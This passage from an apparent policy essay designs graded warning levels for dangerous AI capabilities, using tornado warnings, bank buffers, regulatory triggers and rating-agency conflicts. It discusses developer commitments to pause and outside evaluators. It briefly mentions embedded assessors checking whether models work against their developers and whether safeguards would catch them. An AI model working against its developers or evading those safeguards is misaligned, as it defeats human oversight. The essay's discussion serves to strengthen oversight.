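Switching to a new version of a test can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven systems on two versions of METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the systems were about 20% larger on the newer version, although with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Someone who joined the old results to the new ones might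 conclude that progress had sped up. Costa argues that a forecast that gives a date is meaningful only for a particular version of the measurements behind it. An outlook should name that version, and the issuer should redo the forecast if it changes the test.

### False alarms and tornado warnings

Because of these uncertainties, some outlooks will lapse and many watches will end with the model cleared. Issuers may worry that people will then ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on this, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

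*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms. It found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

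False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. The service later moved towards fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss more tornadoes and give less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in the change.

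Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. But most people thought false alarms were rare in their area, whatever the actual rate, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them. The simple correlations were also very weak, and the researchers urged caution.

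*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor the actual share that were false alarms predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more warnings and more false alarms. The study relied on what people remembered doing, which may differ from what they did.

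Longer notice isn't always better either. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research in which tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties. With longer lead times, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided the warning was false when nothing happened. People could also come to dismiss an AI outlook that stays in place for a year without news, which is another reason to make issuers renew it with a fresh forecast.

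Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, while preparing for a dangerous model can take a company or a government months and a lot of money, so people may have less patience with false alarms. But the recipients would include specialists who could read the evidence behind a warning and see why it had lapsed. The tornado studies are a reason for an issuer to keep false alarms down, but not to withhold a well-supported warning for fear that it might lapse.

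People also need a way to act on a warning. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. They wanted to learn whether people were complacent, and found that most had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. The mobile-home parks where most of the victims died had no storm shelters, a problem that more accurate warnings would not have solved.

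## Attaching actions to each level

The mobile-home residents in Georgia had a good warning but no useful way to respond to it. To avoid that problem with AI models, a developer has to decide in advance what it must do at each warning level. Some responses, such as testing a model more often, are cheap. Others could make the company lose its lead over its rivals, so they should start only when the evidence is stronger.

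### When an action is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule, which comes from the study of weather forecasts, gives a starting point for each action. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being over a capability threshold, and that using it without further precautions would then cause a loss *L*. An action that averts a share *a* of the loss saves *p* × *a* × *L* on average, and costs *C* whether or not the model is over the threshold. The action is worth taking when the average saving exceeds the cost:

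*p > C ÷ (a × L)*

The example below uses invented numbers and a loss of 1,000. Staged access means releasing a model first to a small group of vetted users and widening the group later.

| Action | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Loss averted if the model is over the threshold | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 2 | 10% | 100 | 2% |
| Staged access | 60 | 40% | 400 | 15% |
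| Delay | 300 | 60% | 600 | 50% |

A company that starts all three actions at the same point will either pay for the expensive one too early or start the cheaper ones too late. Starting them all at 2% would mean spending 300 on a delay that saves 12 on average. Waiting until 50% would mean going without staged access at 40%, when it would save 160 for a cost of 60.

The rule treats each action separately, but in practice their effects overlap. If staged access has already cut the possible loss from 1,000 to 600, a delay that averts 60% of the remainder saves 360. At a cost of 300, the delay is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 83%. But if the delay mostly prevents the same misuse as staged access, and the two together avert 65% of the original loss, the delay saves only another 250. It would then not be worth its cost even if the model were certainly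 over the threshold.

Nobody knows the size of the loss to within a factor of ten either. If it were 10,000, the three starting points would fall to 0.2%, 1.5% and 5%. If it were 200, the first two would rise to 10% and 75%, and a delay would never be worthwhile. The order of the actions would stay the same, because it depends only on each action's cost relative to the share of the loss it averts. So the case for grading the responses is much stronger than the case for any particular percentage.

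These thresholds also depend on whose losses the developer counts. A developer bears the whole cost of a delay, but strangers would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. If the developer counted only a quarter of the loss, it would start extra testing at 8% and staged access at 60%, and it would never delay. This is a reason to fix at least some actions before the developer has a valuable model waiting for release.

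Bank regulators, lenders and central banks have tried several ways to reduce the cliff effect at a threshold, and their experience shows how graded responses go wrong.

### Sliding scales

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses, mostly its shareholders' money. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree international standards, sets a minimum of 4.5% for the highest-quality capital and a "conservation buffer" of 2.5% on top. A bank whose capital falls below the combined 7% but stays above the minimum can operate as normal, but it has to keep some of its earnings instead of paying them out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

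| Capital ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* explains that the limits are lightest at the top because banks should be able to enter the buffer from time to time. If entering it had severe consequences, banks would treat 7% as the new minimum. Even so, the step from nothing to 40% is the largest on the scale. Supervisors can also limit how long a bank stays in the buffer, so that it doesn't remain there to undercut its competitors.

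The pandemic was the first large test of the buffers. Supervisors encouraged banks to use them to keep lending, but many banks seem to have held back. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) describes a study of 16 American banking groups. Those with less capital to spare above their buffers restrained lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points compared with the others, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. A study of euro area banks found a gap in lending of about 3.5 points. Another American study found no significant link between spare capital and lending, and in the committee's own data the link disappeared after adjusting for other differences between banks. Governments also supported borrowers so generously that few banks needed their buffers. The evidence that banks were reluctant to use them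 is therefore suggestive but incomplete.

Bankers attribute their reluctance to use capital buffers partly to stigma. In an early 2021 survey of 60 banks, a third of respondents mentioned the risk that markets would see use of the buffer as a sign of weakness, according to IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress*. Investors may have good reason to react, because a bank that uses its buffer will have to rebuild it. Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022) point out in an International Monetary Fund working paper that this prospect weighs on the bank's share price. They estimated that using the buffer would rarely make economic sense for a bank.

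Of 13 jurisdictions that the Basel Committee surveyed, eight tighten the limits on payouts gradually, while five ban all payouts as soon as a bank enters its buffers. If the severity of the rule caused the stigma, markets should react less where the limits tighten gradually. The Committee found no statistically significant relationship, though it could not rule one out. It also cites research suggesting that euro area banks adjust their capital targets even to supervisors' guidance, which carries no automatic penalty.

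An AI developer could face the same problem even with a watch that requires only extra tests. Its customers may react to the word "watch" however light the duties are, so the developer may avoid tests that could lead to one. The low entry point proposed for a watch should help, because if many models go on watch and most are cleared, being on watch is only weak evidence against a developer. An ECB (2020) article on bank buffers recommended clear and convincing communication for a similar reason. Issuers of AI warnings would need to publish how often models on watch are cleared.

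Regulators can also vary the size of a bank's buffer. When lending in a country grows dangerously fast, regulators there can require up to 2.5 percentage points of extra capital. They announce the increase up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, while a reduction takes effect immediately. An outlook could give an AI developer similar notice of which safeguards it will have to adopt and roughly when.

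### Pricing grids

Lenders can set an interest rate for each level of a borrower's performance instead of demanding repayment when performance falls. Suppose a company owes $300 million and pays half a percentage point more in interest if its rating drops from BBB− to BB+. The downgrade costs it $1.5 million a year, whereas with a repayment trigger the whole $300 million could come due at once.

*Performance pricing in bank debt contracts* (Asquith, Beatty and Weber, 2005) distinguishes between grids that lower the interest rate when a borrower's credit quality improves and grids that raise it when credit quality worsens. Lenders use the first kind more often when borrowers are likely to repay early and when it is hard to tell good borrowers from bad ones at the outset. They use the first kind less when several measures together predict credit quality better than one does. This last finding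 is a problem for AI, because judging whether a model is dangerous usually requires several kinds of evidence, and a grid tied to one benchmark would ignore most of them.

Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi (2010), in *Performance-Sensitive Debt*, warn that a grid can do harm even without a sudden demand for cash, because the higher interest brings bankruptcy closer. In their basic model, a loan with a grid is less efficient than a fixed-rate loan of the same market value, and a steeper grid makes it even less efficient. They also find that grids can be useful when lenders know less than the borrower, because a company confident of its prospects can show this by accepting terms that a weaker company would find too risky.

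An AI developer's duties could have a similar effect if they rose steeply while the developer was still building its safeguards. For example, a rule that took engineers away from security work to write daily reports would leave the model less safe. The duties that come with a warning should therefore speed up preparation.

A grid also gives the borrower a reason to manipulate the measure. Lopez Araya, in *Accounting-based performance pricing and real earnings management*, examined loans from 1994 to 2011 whose interest depended on accounting ratios. The borrowers showed unusual activity consistent with changing real business decisions to make their earnings look better. A developer whose duties increase with a test score could similarly give the model fewer tools or less computing power during the test. Only developers near the threshold have much to gain from this if there is just one, but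 with many small steps a developer is nearly always close to a step, though it gains less by avoiding it. A few levels based on several kinds of evidence are a reasonable compromise.

### Grace periods

In April 2020, the European Central Bank expected the pandemic to cause a wave of bond downgrades. Banks in the euro area borrow from the central bank by pledging assets as collateral, and most bonds had to be rated at least BBB− to qualify. If rating agencies had downgraded many bonds below that grade, banks would have been able to borrow less and might have cut their own lending. Those cuts would have weakened businesses and led to further downgrades.

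The ECB (2020) decided on 22 April that bonds that qualified as collateral on 7 April would remain acceptable if their rating stayed at BB or above, two notches below the usual minimum. The concession was due to end in September 2021. Downgraded bonds still lost some collateral value, because the central bank applied a discount, or "haircut", based on their actual rating. With made-up figures, a bank might have borrowed €90 against a €100 bond before a downgrade and €70 after it. Without the concession, it could have borrowed nothing after a downgrade below BBB−.

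De Guindos and Schnabel (2020), who were both senior officials at the central bank, acknowledged in *Improving funding conditions for the real economy during the COVID-19 crisis* that the bank was taking on more risk. They argued that many companies with sound long-term prospects could be downgraded at the same time, and that acting before collateral ran short would keep the crisis from reinforcing itself.

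The central bank extended the concession to June 2022, then stopped accepting the downgraded bonds from 8 July. It withdrew its wider package of collateral measures in three steps ending in March 2024, to "avoid collateral availability cliff effects" (ECB, 2022).

The effect of continuing to accept downgraded bonds is hard to measure. *Gradual phasing-out of pandemic collateral easing measures* (Bakker, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the whole package accounted for about €285 billion of collateral in February 2022, a tenth of the total. Smaller haircuts on all assets and wider acceptance of loans produced over 90% of that, so the concession on downgraded bonds can have contributed only a small part. It may still have reassured banks that a downgrade would not cut off their borrowing, but these figures don't measure that.

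A grace period for AI could protect customers who already depend on a model when it is found to be over a threshold. The developer could let vetted customers keep limited access until a fixed date while refusing new ones. A central bank that accepts a weaker bond can protect itself by lending less against it, but a developer has no similar way to make up for stolen weights. A grace period should therefore apply to customers' access but not delay securing the weights.

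### Early mandatory steps

American bank regulators had warnings and wide powers in the 1980s, but often hesitated to act. In a 1991 review, GAO judged that they should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases it sampled. Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

On the main measure, a bank with capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets counts as well capitalised, and one with at least 8% as adequately capitalised. A bank below 8% must produce a plan to restore its capital, and regulators apply stricter measures to one below 6%. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets or less, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

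GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how this had worked in the financial crisis. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below the adequate level, and 270 of them failed. Every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, although preventing such losses was a main goal of the system. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, slightly less than the 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without going through the process. After accounting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the difference at one to three percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

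The main weakness was using capital as the indicator, because capital falls only after a bank has recognised its losses, by which time it may be too late to save it. Bad loans gave an earlier signal. In the third quarter of 2007, they made up 2.22% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.78% at comparable healthy banks. Many banks also skipped steps. Of the 270 that failed, 40% were already below the 6% level or its equivalent on another measure when the process first applied to them.

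Among 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing a bank did not oblige regulators to act, and the responses that were mandatory depended on a signal that came late. In a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure.

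The prospect of intervention did encourage banks to hold extra capital, and the 90-day rule gave possible buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. The system also helped state regulators close banks despite strong pressure to wait. GAO recommended adding earlier triggers that would require forceful action, but noted that more sensitive triggers would also catch more healthy banks.

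AI capability thresholds could have the same flaw as the capital ratio. Developers tend to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold only after it has the dangerous capability, and a jump in capability between models can skip a warning level. Some action should therefore be mandatory when earlier, less certain evidence leads to an outlook or a watch. These actions should take little effort or money, so that less is wasted on false alarms.

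### Which actions begin where

The table below applies these lessons to the illustrative outlook, watch and reached levels. "Automatic" means the developer must act once the level applies, and "judgement" means someone has to decide.

| Action | Outlook | Watch | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests | Automatic: monthly instead of quarterly | Automatic: full review within 45 days, with one extension | Automatic: after each round of further training |
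| Safeguard readiness | Automatic: start work and set a completion date | Automatic: finish the safeguards and try them on the model | Automatic: safeguards in force before outside use |
| Weight security | Automatic: plan and fund the next upgrade | Automatic: limit access to staff who need it | Automatic: full protection that the framework requires |
| Notice to authorities | Automatic: forecast and assumptions | Automatic: start and result of the review | Automatic: immediate notice |
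| Staged access | None | Judgement: vetted users only, if the chance seems above about 15% | Automatic at first; judgement on when to widen it |
| Pause | None | Judgement: stop insecure work, or delay release if the chance seems above about 50% | Automatic: no release or further training until the safeguards are in force |

An outlook requires only fairly modest steps, and they remain useful if it lapses because the developer will probably need better tests and security later anyway, so they can be automatic. Staged access and delay are much more burdensome, so below the threshold the decision to use them depends on how likely a crossing seems. The 15% and 50% figures come from the earlier example, and a developer would have to replace them with its own estimates for each danger.

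A pause during a watch can be partial. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, which gave its teams a reason to meet the rules quickly. At the "reached" level, the length of the pause depends on how well the developer has prepared. If the safeguards take four months to build and the developer starts when the model crosses the threshold, it has to pause for four months. If an outlook led it to start three months earlier, it pauses for one month, and if it started four months earlier, it doesn't have to pause.

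If a model jumps straight to a watch or to the threshold, its developer takes on all the lower levels' duties at once. This partly recreates the sudden increase in duties that graded levels are meant to avoid, and no choice of levels can fully prevent it. The developer can give existing customers a grace period, but it has to secure the weights and stop further training immediately.

### The case against flexibility

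Any graded system gives a company more chances to decide that the serious step isn't needed yet. The company can extend a review, estimate the probability at just below the threshold for action, or call a new safeguard good enough. Each decision may look reasonable, but together they can make the company's promise to act meaningless. The record of bank regulators before 1991 supports this fear, and so does their slow response to their own watch lists before the financial crisis.

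This became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the implied promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not in place. The promise had always had exceptions, starting with one for an extreme emergency in the 2023 version. A later version let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would press the US government to act.

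The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the fixed levels were meant to make Anthropic do what it had promised even when that became burdensome, or at least admit that it hadn't. The new policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but he objects that Anthropic judges its own argument, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He also objects that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Finally, he criticizes Anthropic for no longer committing to stay ready to pause, because an unprepared company may not even consider pausing when it should.

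The defenders reply that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring a model over a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks it helps that the new Risk Reports cannot block a release, because the people writing them have less reason to play down what they find. thezvi agrees that this makes honest reporting more likely. He also concedes that if a government made the decision instead, officials could use their veto over releases as leverage for other purposes.

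In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain why they came to favour the change after disliking it at first. Anthropic had three options, as they see it. It could keep its promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the third option because they think a company should not keep a commitment it won't follow in practice.

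They also say the change gave up the credible signal of danger that an actual pause would have sent, which might have pushed governments and rival companies to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the Risk Reports and published goals that Anthropic offered in exchange.

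Evidence supports both sides. Rating agencies are reluctant to downgrade a company when doing so would raise the interest on its loans, which supports Anthropic's point that heavy consequences can bias an assessment. But the bank regulators' experience shows that an honest early assessment can go unused for more than a year if nobody has to respond. Removing the consequences may improve the warning while making it less likely that anyone acts on it.

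Google DeepMind's option to move an alert threshold raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because the company could use it to put off an inconvenient review.

### A fixed floor

A developer can keep much of the flexibility without losing the commitment if some actions stay automatic once a model reaches the capability threshold. In the illustrative scheme, the developer must then secure the weights, notify the authorities, and neither release the model nor train it further until the safeguards are in force. The warning levels below the threshold only prepare for these actions. For example, a developer can use its judgement about staged access during a watch, but a long record of careful judgement during the watch doesn't excuse it from applying the safeguards at the threshold.

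Preparation also makes the floor easier to keep. Anthropic's old promise was hard to believe partly because a pause could have been long. If a company has already built most of the safeguards, keeping its word means pausing for weeks instead of many months, so it has less reason to misread the test results.

A developer should not be able to redefine the floor when it suits them. When the European Central Bank extended its grace period, it still judged which bonds qualified by their ratings on 7 April 2020. A developer could likewise freeze the threshold on the day a watch begins and apply any new definition only to later models. It could still correct a faulty alert threshold if it published the old setting, the new one and the reason for the change, and finished any review already under way.

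The hardest objection is that a floor binds only the companies that adopt it, so a careful developer could stop and be overtaken by a careless one. The floor should therefore contain only measures that a company would keep whatever its rivals did. Anthropic made a narrow promise of this kind in the rewritten policy, to keep its existing protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. A promise to withstand the most capable state attackers would not belong in the floor if nobody can yet keep it.

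If a company thinks it must be able to proceed without a required safeguard in an emergency, it can state that exception in advance and make it difficult to use. Anthropic's new policy already requires its board and the trust that oversees the company to approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors' risks played a major role in the decision to proceed. A stricter version would require that approval before the release, along with a public statement naming the missing safeguard. The company could still go ahead, but not by quietly deciding that the threshold was further away. This protection would still be weak because the company can rewrite the rule.

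## Who issues the warning and who is told

AI companies mostly assess their own models, unlike credit rating agencies, which grade debt issued by others. The executives who hope to launch a model therefore also judge whether it is close to a capability threshold. If the company can rewrite its own rules, they can usually also decide whether to warn anyone.

### Who pays for bad news

Credit rating agencies have a conflict of interest because the borrowers they rate also pay them. A strict agency may lose customers to a lenient one, and if a borrower with a lenient rating defaults, the investors who trusted that rating bear the loss.

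Who pays seems to affect the grades. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P, but they rose after borrowers began to pay, and the difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds where the conflict of interest was strongest, such as those likely to bring in large fees. The comparison is unusually good evidence that payment matters because both agencies were judging the same bonds, though it doesn't show which agency was more accurate.

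*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) showed that leniency can enter a rating when staff adjust a model's result. The paper examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debts. A leading agency used a statistical model to calculate how much of each security deserved an AAA rating, but its staff often allowed more. The securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

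AI assessors also consider more than test scores. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and no test is yet good enough to replace such a judgment. An issuer could make bias easier to spot by publishing the warning level that the tests alone indicate, the level it chose, and the reason for any difference.

An AI company has a conflict of interest even though it has no client to please. Warning about its own model brings delayed releases, extra security and nervous customers, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders. No comparable study measures how much this biases AI companies, because outsiders rarely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both issued warnings on uncertain evidence, so the conflict does not always prevent warnings.

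### Four possible issuers

Company officers can issue a warning soonest because they see the results first. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to them, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defines the Critical threshold while still deciding whether Astra was over it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The rewrite may have been overdue, but a company in that position has an opportunity to change the
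result of its assessment by redefining the threshold.

A board or trust is further from the launch schedule. Anthropic's executives must share each Risk Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, but usually only after approving it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. These powers make the trust a useful check, though it still depends on staff to tell it that something is wrong.

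Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch, but if the developer chooses and pays them, they have the same conflict of interest as a rating agency. Even honest evaluators can produce a biased result if the developer can choose which verdict to publish. Suppose a model should be on watch, and each of three evaluators has an independent 80% chance of finding that it should. If the developer hires one of them and publishes the verdict, the model goes on watch 80% of the time. If it consults all three in private and publishes the mildest verdict, the model goes on watch only when all three agree, or about 51% of the time.

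A government institute doesn't need the developer's fees and can use classified information. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a company can't assess that danger alone. But officials may want to protect a national champion, or use the threat of a warning to get something else from the company.

Splitting the authority between developers and outside evaluators could reduce these problems. The developer could put its own model on watch at any time, since speed matters and it sees the evidence first. Only an outside evaluator could end the watch or declare the model clear. All developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would assign the evaluators, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. This wouldn't help if the developer hid the results that should have led to a watch, so the evaluators would also need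 regular access to the developer's best internal models.

### What outside reviewers can do now

Anthropic's rules give reviewers a fairly strong position once a review begins. Anthropic must choose people with no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with almost nothing removed. They can publish their disagreements, their opinion of the public version's redactions and any concerns about the company's conduct, but they may not reveal confidential information.

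A review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund call that threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic's determination of November 2026 may have met it, but the determination rested partly on what the company expected from future models, and the rule applies to a model that has already crossed it. Anthropic calls the whole practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

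The timetable is a bigger problem for warnings. Anthropic's reviewers normally receive a report after executives have approved it, and are asked to comment within 30 days of receiving it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first notice. A review on Anthropic's schedule that began on the day of the notice could have ended after the launch.

OpenAI's rules commit it to less. The company "may" ask outside experts to help assess a risk or test the safeguards of a model approaching a new tier, and their opinions go to its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind also brings in outside experts when it thinks it needs them. Neither company's rules allow an outsider to put a model on watch.

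Reviewers sometimes get more access than the rules require. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise regularly, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. This is the closest existing practice to an independent outlook because it assesses companies and not just individual models.

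Access during development is important because a test of the finished model comes too late to give much warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. In September 2026, leading companies promised some outsiders access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked resources or if companies ignored their findings.

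In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

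The terms are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its report. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

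NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. For a warning system, what the assessors examine matters as much as their access. In this first phase, they examine whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. None of the four assessors is assigned to decide how close a model is to a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

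On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, although her firm sells such assessments.

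*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. For a warning, the delay uses up some of the lead time, so the delay needs a short, fixed limit. Reviewers can also save time by checking a developer's method without repeating its tests. OpenAI says it used this kind of review when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

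### Internal, confidential or public

A warning can reach three main audiences.

| Audience | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and directors | Frank discussion with little risk of alarm | Nobody outside can prepare or check the judgement | A score that starts an internal review at OpenAI |
| Authorities, key defenders and perhaps rivals, in confidence | Defenders can start before attackers know | Leaks, unequal treatment and no public check | Anthropic's talks with US officials before it announced Claude Mythos Preview |
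| Everyone | The widest preparation, and a record to check | Attackers, rivals and worried customers all hear it too | OpenAI's notice on Astra |

A public warning reaches defenders whom nobody thought to put on a confidential list. A hospital or small software company may need to repair its systems as urgently as a large bank, but is much less likely to get a call from the Treasury. There is little evidence that a public warning alone helps these defenders, since the defenders in Project Glasswing also had access to the model.

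A public warning also gives staff something to compare with the company's private evidence. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if a public warning was milder than that evidence. The company accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy and promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

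The objection about attackers is serious but so far untested. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to steal or misuse a model because of a warning issued since 2025, though a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft. The danger is greater with a watch, which points to a particular model whose safeguards may be unfinished, than with an outlook, which concerns models that mostly do not exist yet.

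Rivals might speed up after a warning because they fear falling behind or because they learn that an ability is within reach. There is no public evidence that they have, but seven warnings are too few to rule it out, and companies make such decisions in private. A week after OpenAI's notice on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios. That suggests Anthropic felt no need to slow down, but not that it sped up. A rival's warning would not be enough for OpenAI to relax its own requirements. OpenAI can relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would also have to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment.

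A warning can also serve as an advertisement, because a model that might break into any computer sounds like a very capable product. David Sacks made this point in April when he complained that Anthropic was good at scaring people during launches. Nobody has shown that the warnings increased sales. Still, readers have reason to trust a warning more if the company gives something up, as when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, and if an outsider has confirmed the main finding.

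An issuer can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and publicity by publishing the warning level but keeping the dangerous details confidential. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with its list of weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. The public could know the list existed without learning which abilities a weapon-maker should look for.

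In the illustrative scheme, the issuer could publish an outlook immediately. For a watch, it could tell the authorities and the most important defenders immediately, secure the weights, and make the watch public within a week. It could tell rivals with similar models at the same time as the defenders, so that those rivals can test their own. The confidential period has to be short because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some recipients could trade shares on the news.

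### What the notice should contain

OpenAI was open about its doubts in its notice of 7 August 2026, but it gave no probability and no date for its next statement. Updates followed on 18 August and 1 September, but until they appeared, readers couldn't tell whether the tests were going well, going badly or still running.

OpenAI gave the news first to a media outlet, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised to work with government agencies but did not say whether it had already told them. Briefing a reporter can make the coverage more accurate, but the people who have to repair systems or answer worried customers need to hear before everyone else, or at least at the same time. Otherwise they spend the first hours finding out what the warning means while others ask them what to do.

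A useful notice gives the probability, the period it covers, what the company is doing, what readers should do, and when they will hear more. Here is an invented notice that does none of this:

> Our upcoming models may soon have powerful cyber capabilities. We take this very seriously and are working closely with partners to prepare.

A precise version might read:

> **Outlook for cyberattacks, 1 December 2026.** We estimate a 60% chance that one of our models will be over our top cyber threshold by 1 December 2027. Our assessors' estimates ranged from 40% to 75%. None of our models is over the threshold today. Our best model completed 9 of 20 practice attacks in November, up from 4 in June, with the same tools and computing budget. We now test every month and will finish upgrading the security of our weights by 1 June. People who maintain widely used software can apply today for help finding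 flaws. Customers do not need to change anything. We briefed the national cyber agency this morning. We will issue our next statement on 1 March, or within two days if our assessment changes.

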